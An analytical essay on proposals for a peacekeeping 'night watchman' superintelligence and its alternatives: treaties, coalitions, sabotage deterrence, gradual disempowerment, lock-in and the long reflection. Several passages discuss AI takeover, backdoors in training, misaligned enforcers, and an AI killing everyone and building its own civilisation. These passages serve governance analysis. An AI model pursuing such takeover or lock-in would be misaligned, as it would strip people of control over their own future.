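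Neyman wants surveillance to be as unintrusive as possible, but someone growing a virus in a garage is much harder to spot than an army massing on a border. One commenter suggested using AI inspectors that search only for self-replicating weapons. After each search, operators would wipe the AI's memory and keep only the official report, which is impossible with human inspectors. Another commenter answered that people have no reason to believe a government that says it is searching only for bioweapons, and that once such searches are normal, the government will be tempted to use them for other things. Wiping the AI's memory helps only if the people being watched can verify it.

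The night watchman would either block the training of rival superintelligences or audit them closely. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely let other AIs become more capable over time. Neyman suggests it could earn the resources for this in the ordinary economy. The most capable AI in the world would then always be the one that could disarm any country, and its advantage over human institutions would keep growing.

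### Getting it agreed, and getting rid of it

Neyman wants the major powers to agree on a written document setting out the night watchman's duties, then monitor its training closely enough to be sure that nobody has given it a back door. He would accept an arrangement about half as good, in which the powers mostly trust the process. He is optimistic because the American states agreed on a constitution despite bitter disputes over representation and the slave trade. But that precedent is grim, because the enslaved people whom the compromise harmed most had no part in the negotiations.

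A panel of people, AIs or both could settle disputes that arise later, much as courts interpret laws. The night watchman could also simulate a panel and do whatever its members would agree on, or work out a fair bargain that gives each country weight in proportion to its power.

Changing the night watchman's duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman doesn't want the rule to name the United States and China, because they might not matter in 100 years. He leaves open how to decide which countries count as major powers. Deciding this would be especially hard in a world where nobody can fight a war. A consensus rule also lets any one major power keep the night watchman forever. A major power that had gained territory just before the borders froze would have a strong reason to veto any change.

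### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. If the night watchman prevents all invasions, China would have to give up that option permanently, and might refuse to sign. Neyman therefore considers an explicit exception that would allow China to invade Taiwan, which he thinks would be sad but perhaps necessary.

The exception would leave Taiwan worse off than it is now, because China currently has to consider that the United States might defend the island. A night watchman that prevents wars between great powers might have to stop the United States from intervening while letting China invade. The treaty would therefore have to specify who may help Taiwan as well as who may attack it. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the exception could give one founding power a large advantage over the other.

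The United States has long dealt with this problem by not saying clearly whether it would fight. An AI whose duties are written down, and whose training both sides have inspected, can't easily be as vague. If the document doesn't cover Taiwan, both governments will try to find out what the night watchman would do there, and whichever one dislikes the answer has a reason to leave the treaty.

Invasion is also hard to define. A commenter asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The commenter also asked about a state that begins killing an ethnic minority, which then tries to secede. Neyman's list covers the genocide but not the secession, and the night watchman might have to protect the minority without deciding whether it may form its own state.

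### If nobody can go to war

Banning war would also change the outcome of peaceful negotiations. Another commenter pointed out that war is the last resort when talks fail, and that if it becomes impossible, whatever replaces it will matter a lot.

Suppose two countries are negotiating over ten units of water from a river, and each would end up with the equivalent of one unit if they fought over it. Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of their gains over having no deal, gives them five units each. Now suppose the night watchman prevents them from going to war. Without a deal, the upstream country would build a dam that gives it six units, wastes four, and leaves none for the downstream country. The Nash solution then gives the upstream country eight units and the downstream country two, which is three fewer than before, even though the night watchman took neither side.

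On Earth, the treaty could make existing property rights the default. But nobody owns most of space, so the treaty's founders would have to decide some very hard questions at the start, even though the aim was to postpone them until people were wiser.

### Judges and growing duties

Neyman's plan also needs powerful states to accept the rulings of an impartial judge. A commenter noted that they have rarely done so, even though human judges with little personal stake in a dispute have always been available. The commenter also doubted that better ways to make binding promises would help much, because countries could already promise to attack anyone who breaks a certain rule, and the main obstacle may be that they don't know which rules they want. An AI could still be better than people at enforcing a rule without exploiting its power, which seems to me a more realistic benefit than better judgement.

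An AI might not be impartial. In some experiments, training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general, which suggests that models learn values in bundles. A commenter inferred that an AI night watchman would probably have many values besides keeping the peace, and that countries would notice this when deciding whether to appoint it.

The list of duties also tends to grow. Neyman began with preventing extinction, then added preventing wars, and then policing negotiations and claims to space. He argues that if England had given the other major powers parts of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the rest of the galaxy, nobody should honour the deal today. One critic answered that nobody would, just as most of the world ignored the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided up the lands outside Europe. The critic thought such extra duties would be enough to make major countries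 reject the whole plan. A narrower version, which another commenter calls a "Guardian AI", would prevent only rival superintelligences and self-replicating weapons.

I think the narrower version is much better, because governments are more likely to agree that nobody should release a plague than to agree on what counts as an underhanded tactic. But the narrower version would need almost as much surveillance, and it would let one country use AI to spread disruptive propaganda in another. Any version comes close to a worldwide monopoly on violence. One commenter called this an existential risk in itself, since the system could become corrupt or turn out to be misaligned or permanent.

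### Several watchmen, or a treaty

Neyman offers several variants for a world in which the powers don't trust a single system.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the peace | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One night watchman | An AI stronger than any state | Nobody can overrule it if it goes wrong |
| Specialised systems | Separate AIs for biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy | Some threats fall between them |
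| Checks and balances | One AI decides, another checks that the decision is within its powers, and a third acts | All three may share a fault |
| Two national watchmen | A Chinese AI oversees the United States and its allies, and an American AI oversees everyone else | Nobody settles their disagreements |
| Soft power | An AI that negotiates but has no weapons | A determined aggressor can ignore it |
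| Conventional treaty | Governments that inspect each other's AI projects | It lasts only as long as they comply |

Taiwan is also a problem for the two national watchmen, because the American one would try to stop a Chinese invasion and the Chinese one would try to stop the American one from interfering. The checks and balances are more promising because they make it harder for one faulty system to start using force on its own, but they don't settle what the rules should be.

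The conventional treaty is the only arrangement in the table that doesn't need an AI that people can trust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, much of the proposal covers how to verify compliance. Inspectors would have to watch data centres and researchers, which is far less intrusive than watching everyone who could grow a virus. People could keep using today's safe AI, but they would have to wait for whatever more advanced AI could do for them.

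Drexler also thinks the world can do without a dominant AI. *The Open Agency Model* argues that people could instead deploy many systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, although this may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to get.

### A coalition that votes

Dalrymple wanted a founding coalition to bargain over the AI's policy and vote on whether to run it, which would leave much more of the decision with people. One AI system would help the members' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes to negotiate. If the bargain involved a lottery, the random numbers would come from a public source that anyone could check. The final vote would use a weighted majority, or another rule that a weighted majority preferred.

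The weights determine who has power. Dalrymple's coalition needs enough of the decision-makers who influence the course of AI, which in practice means governments and companies with a lot of computing power. A country without advanced chips would have almost no say in a policy that might control its electricity supply. It would have to rely on the safety specification, which is supposed to guarantee a minimum for everyone, including people who had no vote.

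Researchers often say that a safe AI must be *competitive*, meaning about as capable and cheap as the unsafe alternatives, because otherwise people won't use it. Dalrymple argued in 2022 that this standard is stricter than necessary. He thought a strong enough coalition could negotiate the adoption of a somewhat less competitive plan if it was clearly better than the default for every member.

Suppose two countries can either race ahead or use slower AI that a gatekeeper has checked. If both race, each has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing, so the expected value is 80. If both use the checked AI, the gain is only 90, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 2 per cent, so the expected value is 88.2. Both are better off with the less competitive AI, as Dalrymple says.

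But each country would do even better by racing alone. If racing alone gives a benefit of 130 with an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 115.7, so a country might sign the agreement and then break it. Even an agreement that benefits everyone therefore needs some way to detect and deter cheating.

The ARIA programme that Dalrymple founded no longer expects such an agreement soon. Ammann's May 2026 plan concludes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and concentrates instead on making society more resilient. This is a sensible response because a country can secure its own power grid without international agreement, but it doesn't stop another country from training a dangerous AI. The programme still plans to study how people affected by an AI system can deliberate about acceptable risks, and how to bargain when information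 about their preferences is incomplete. That work could help with a national grid even if a worldwide coalition never forms.

### Why rivals might sabotage the project

If a country tried to build a night watchman alone, it could provoke the war that the night watchman was meant to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state has reason to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. They call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

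The attacks could begin with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing an insider to tamper with the training data. A state could then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

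A promise that the AI will only keep the peace wouldn't reassure a rival much. From outside, a data centre training a night watchman looks the same as one training a weapon, and the finished system would be able to destroy the rival's missiles. So Neyman is right to want the major powers involved from the start.

The threat of sabotage could also make an agreement more stable. In the two-country example, suppose a country that races alone has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked, which would reduce its outcome to 50. Racing alone is then worth ½ × 115.7 + ½ × 50, or about 83, which is less than the 88.2 it gets by keeping the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use this leverage to demand inspections. AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, and both sides could share an off-switch.

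This stand-off depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing and judge it correctly. A government that mistakes an ordinary chatbot project for a bid for dominance might bomb a data centre. Even Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stand-off to last for decades, so it might buy time for a treaty but can't replace one.

### The situation in late 2026

So far, national governments have done more to control AI than any coalition. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced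 models, which returned on 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) took the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government can act quickly against a model it considers dangerous, which is part of a gatekeeper's job. But in October the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could share a model with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for any international plan, because the night watchman, the treaty and the sabotage stand-off all depend on rivals being able to inspect each other's AI.

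Some AI companies say they want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still thinks stopping would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to chips.

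Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so restraint by one company achieves very little unless others join in. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that the company asking for a slowdown was ahead of its competitors. The clearest progress between countries is a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't let either side check what the other is training.

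AI leaders also disagree about whether people should ever give an AI this kind of authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work and co-wrote the paper on sabotage, had rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also argued for keeping people in charge. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported him saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security.

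Castro distinguishes between letting machines govern people and letting them do more of people's work. A night watchman would do both. It could shoot down a missile under human orders, but deciding whether a blockade of Taiwan counts as an invasion is an act of government. If people keep that decision, the countries that control the vote can protect their allies and themselves, but if the AI makes it, the founding powers have to accept its answer even when they think it is wrong.

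## What would be lost or left at risk if the constraints held?

Suppose the major powers agree on a night watchman, and it works. Nobody invades another country or releases an engineered plague, and no AI breaks through anyone's boundary. People still die of cancer, because a tumour doesn't violate a boundary. They may also lose control of their economy to AI systems that obey every rule. The night watchman may still be in charge a thousand years later, whether or not anyone wants it.

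### The price of delay

An AI that maximised a correct statement of human values would cure cancer as soon as it could, whereas one that only kept the peace would leave the cure to human scientists. If it also blocked the training of more capable AI, the scientists would have to wait for their best tools.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated the cost of delaying technology, with the whole accessible universe in mind. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10¹³. If ten billion people could live around each, every century of delay would lose about 10²³ lives, which is more than ten trillion a second. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. (People now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from expanding badly, as the encyclopedia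 entry *Astronomical waste* points out.)

This sounds like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last T years and be equally valuable in each, and humanity has a probability p of surviving to enjoy it. A delay of d years that raises this probability by r breaks even when

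(p + r)(T − d) = pT, and so d = rT/(p + r).

If T is a billion years and p is 80 per cent, raising p by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 12 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million. A 30-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by just one in 40 million.

The calculation counts people who never come to exist as a loss. On a *person-affecting* view, only people who are alive now or will exist anyway matter. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

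Suppose that AI without constraints would soon end ageing and disease, provided it didn't kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so in each year of delay about 0.7 per cent of the people AI could have saved would die. If p is again 80 per cent, raising it by one percentage point is now worth a delay of only about 20 months. More than a fifth of the people alive today would die during a 30-year delay, so even eliminating a 20 per cent risk of extinction wouldn't quite make up for it.

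The two answers differ by a factor of about seven million because of an ethical disagreement, so a coalition can't decide how long to wait without taking a position on the kind of question it hoped to postpone. But the second calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that people get no new medicine while they wait. A gatekeeper could approve an AI that designs cancer drugs, and Neyman's night watchman would let other AIs become more capable as it improved. How much is lost by waiting depends mainly on how much useful AI the constraints allow.

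Extinction may also be a smaller loss than Bostrom assumed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that another species might evolve intelligence on Earth, or that aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe. If that made preventing extinction 75 per cent less valuable, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 3 million years. More importantly, he argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must therefore think that this civilisation would be worse than ours. So even the case for preventing a takeover relies on some view about what makes a future good.

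### Losing influence without a violation

The threats in *AI Neorealism* include an economic squeeze, in which AI systems acquire nearly everything through innocent deals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose influence in this way over the economy, culture and government. (Ammann is one of the paper's authors.)

They start with why these institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that the institutions can't run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers,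 which limits the damage it can do before it dies out.

AI could remove this dependence gradually. A company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for a manager, so other companies have to copy it. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. The government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. If AI also does the policing and paperwork, the government loses little by ignoring voters. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying for looser rules and shaping public opinion.

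Solving one part of the problem can make another worse. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people become more dependent than ever on a state that relies less on them. None of this requires an AI to seek power and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, every AI could be following its own specification correctly.

People might even get richer throughout. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of the world's spending and AI systems direct 5 per cent. If people's spending grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI systems' spending grows by 20 per cent, then after 30 years people spend 2.4 times as much as before, but their share of the total has fallen to 16 per cent. Nothing in those 30 years breaks a rule that everyone must live at least as well as before. The more extreme version, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities,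 would break it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think this underestimates democracy. Voters don't want to starve, so they will demand redistribution, and people who receive a large share of the wealth will remain the economy's main customers. Kulveit and colleagues compared governments funded by AI to oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory about oil states concerned income that comes from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. A government that taxes privately owned AI still needs the owners to cooperate. And if one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a leader who would take its profits and share them out.

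This is convincing as long as election results are binding. But leaders accept defeat partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to keep them in office, and AI could replace both. Democracy is therefore probably good protection while people still staff the state but much weaker once they don't, so a lot depends on whether people act early.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives some reason to think they will. He objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people organise against technologies they fear, sometimes before the technologies arrive. This makes a smooth decline less likely, though the opposition could still lose, or the conflict could itself be disastrous.

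A night watchman might make states slightly less likely to hand work over to AI. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that competition between states is one of the main reasons they would do this, and that they will be under less pressure to compete economically if nobody can go to war.

Could a safety specification rule out gradual disempowerment? In the form of Dalrymple's features, one attempt would be

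f(τ) = min(0, h(τ) − 0.5),

where h(τ) is the lowest share of the world's spending that people direct at any time in the course of events τ. The 30-year example scores about −0.34, so a gatekeeper would reject a plan that led to it.

It is hard to decide what counts as directing. A manager who approves everything an AI recommends still formally directs the spending, and a company could employ thousands of people just to do this. The feature also doesn't identify which deal to forbid, because no single deal does the damage. An AI enforcing it would probably have to limit how much AI systems may own or spend, which would give companies and countries a strong incentive to evade the limit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several other measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws, but they say that nobody has a concrete,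 plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. A specification could probably cover who owns what, but it is much harder to specify that people still understand their institutions well enough to run them.

### Would a temporary arrangement end?

Lock-in can be a matter of degree. Forethought uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain.

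A dominant power could lock in a constitution by training an AI to enforce it, giving that AI control of the army and police, and storing copies in several places. It could run the original copy from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted from it. A night watchman AI would need many of the same capabilities and safeguards, since it has to be stronger than any army, resist tampering and stay faithful to a founding document. It would differ mainly in how little the document covers and in whether people can end the arrangement.

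Goldstein and Salib doubt that lock-in is likely, because it requires an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and liberal democracies have elections and separated powers partly to prevent one. This argument is reassuring only about a world without a night watchman, because a night watchman would have uncontested military dominance by design.

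An obvious precaution is an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, perhaps after 20 years or after AI has done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started five years later, and these came into force four years after that. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

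Letting a night watchman expire is more dangerous than letting a satellite agreement expire. If renewal talks failed and the night watchman shut down, countries could start racing to build dangerous AI again. The country most likely to win the race could then demand a great deal in return for renewal. Neyman's consensus rule avoids that danger but makes the arrangement more likely to become permanent.

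How much people need to know about values before they end the arrangement depends on what replaces it. If the replacement is a CEV system, they need a full account of human values, or a procedure they trust to find one. If it is a set of ordinary institutions that can cope with dangerous technology, people mainly need good evidence that the defences work. They would also have to agree on who may claim space and which digital minds can vote. Those are difficult moral questions, but a CEV system would have to answer far more.

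Values could also become locked in even if the night watchman worked perfectly. MacAskill expects that people may be able to choose the values of their children and the AIs they create, and eventually to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could then make himself permanently certain that his religion is true. Neyman wants the night watchman to prevent lock-in, but stopping the zealot would mean overriding his control of his own mind. If enough people did the same, society could lose the ability to correct its mistakes without anyone's boundary being violated.

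### What the time is for

The philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three phases: becoming safe, working out what to aim for, and achieving it. He calls the middle phase the *long reflection*. In a passage from *The Precipice* that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, he writes that existential security would give us "room to breathe". Suggested lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to a million years. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes MacAskill describing tens of thousands of years in which people would put off settling the stars. By Bostrom's arithmetic, 10,000 years is only 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future, so the wait would be worthwhile even if it improved decisions very slightly.

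The economist Robin Hanson thinks the harm would be political. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he argues that small local choices often add up, within decades, to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government much more intrusive than one that only prevents nuclear war and pandemics. People would also get used to a static world, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Ord wants only the minimum of binding international rules, which would avoid the intrusive government but wouldn't stop the gradual changes that worry Hanson.

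Ordinary economic growth causes a similar problem. Goldstein and Salib calculate that at 3 per cent a year, the economy would grow more than 350-fold in 200 years. A reflection meant to prepare for radical change would therefore have to block growth, or the change would arrive before the reflection was over. Alternatively, liberal societies may have been engaged in a long reflection for centuries, in which case it isn't clear what its supporters want to add.

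Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that preparing for the long reflection could settle questions the reflection is meant to decide. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their intelligence before reflecting, but whether to change human nature is one of the main questions they would be reflecting on. The political changes needed to make the world safe could be as hard to undo as the enhancement.

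AI might do the reflecting much faster. Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that gets through millions of years of thought in an hour. If it reached conclusions that most people rejected, either society would have to obey it anyway, or it would have to persuade people like anyone else and might fail. The same choice arises with CEV, which is a good reason to postpone it until people can examine its answer without an emergency forcing them to accept it. MIRI's staged plan did this. Neyman originally meant to write something like a constitution for a world government, but decided to leave that to people who will have much better AI advisers.

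MacAskill now prefers a broader goal than the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses its title for a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. Besides very low catastrophic risk, its likely features include material abundance, the ability to avoid war, a wide range of possible futures and decision-making that tends to favour better arguments.

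A utopian chooses an ideal society in advance and aims for it, but past utopias tend to look dystopian to later generations. A "protopian" fixes the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill thinks that isn't enough when superintelligence will create many huge problems at once and people will face choices such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

His more formal definition of viatopia requires an expected value of at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib object to the threshold. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the best feasible future and an 80 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Keeping democracy would certainly lead to a society worth 45 per cent. Only the coup could produce viatopia, but its expected value is just 10 per cent.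 This seems a good reason to use viatopia as a description of what helps rather than as a threshold to reach regardless of the risk.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe and achieving a good future are separate problems, and that the second may be bigger. He uses S for the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and F for the value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then S × F.

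If S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, which are close to his own estimates, the expected value is 8 per cent.

| Change | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate all risk (S = 100 per cent) | 10 per cent | 2 points |
| Achieve the best feasible future if we survive (F = 100 per cent) | 80 per cent | 72 points |
| Make the future a little better (F = 12.5 per cent) | 10 per cent | 2 points |

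On these figures, there is 36 times as much to gain from flourishing as from surviving, and raising F by 2.5 points is worth as much as eliminating the risk.

The low estimate of F is the most controversial step. MacAskill thinks a future could seem wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what is possible, perhaps because people make a moral mistake they never notice. Someone who thinks any free and prosperous future is nearly as good as the best would put F at 90 per cent, which would more than double the gain from reducing the risk. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that F may be much harder to change. People know roughly how to make a laboratory safer, but they know much less about how to make the next billion years 2.5 points better. He therefore claims only that the two problems are of similar priority.

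### Should safety come first?

There is a strong case for putting safety first, even if nobody knows what the best future looks like. Extinction is permanent, but people can improve a disappointing future as long as they are alive and free to change it. People can also agree much more easily on what to prevent than on what to aim for, and later generations will probably understand the harder questions better. If future generations matter as much as Bostrom thinks, waiting would lose almost nothing.

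The main reason to doubt it is that we may not be able to postpone the harder questions. MacAskill expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Anyone who sets up a night watchman has to decide who gets a veto and who may claim space, and those decisions could last as long as the night watchman does.

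Safety can also conflict directly with a good future. If many people could cause a catastrophe, the simplest protection is to limit power to very few of them. MacAskill told Wiblin that this is "not an insane view", but that any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and be less likely than most people to reconsider them. Suppose a safety system raises S from 80 to 99 per cent, but concentrates power so much that F falls from 10 to 8 per cent. The system then slightly lowers the expected value, from 8 to 7.92 per cent.

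A future stuck at 8 per cent would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the system would also have failed as a safety measure. MacAskill counts such a future as survival only because S in his model covers just near-total losses. Safety should therefore come first only if it includes keeping the future open. The founding powers could do this in some fairly undemanding ways, without first deciding what kind of future they want. They could delay claims to space, set expiry dates on their agreements, and make sure that no single country controls the AI.
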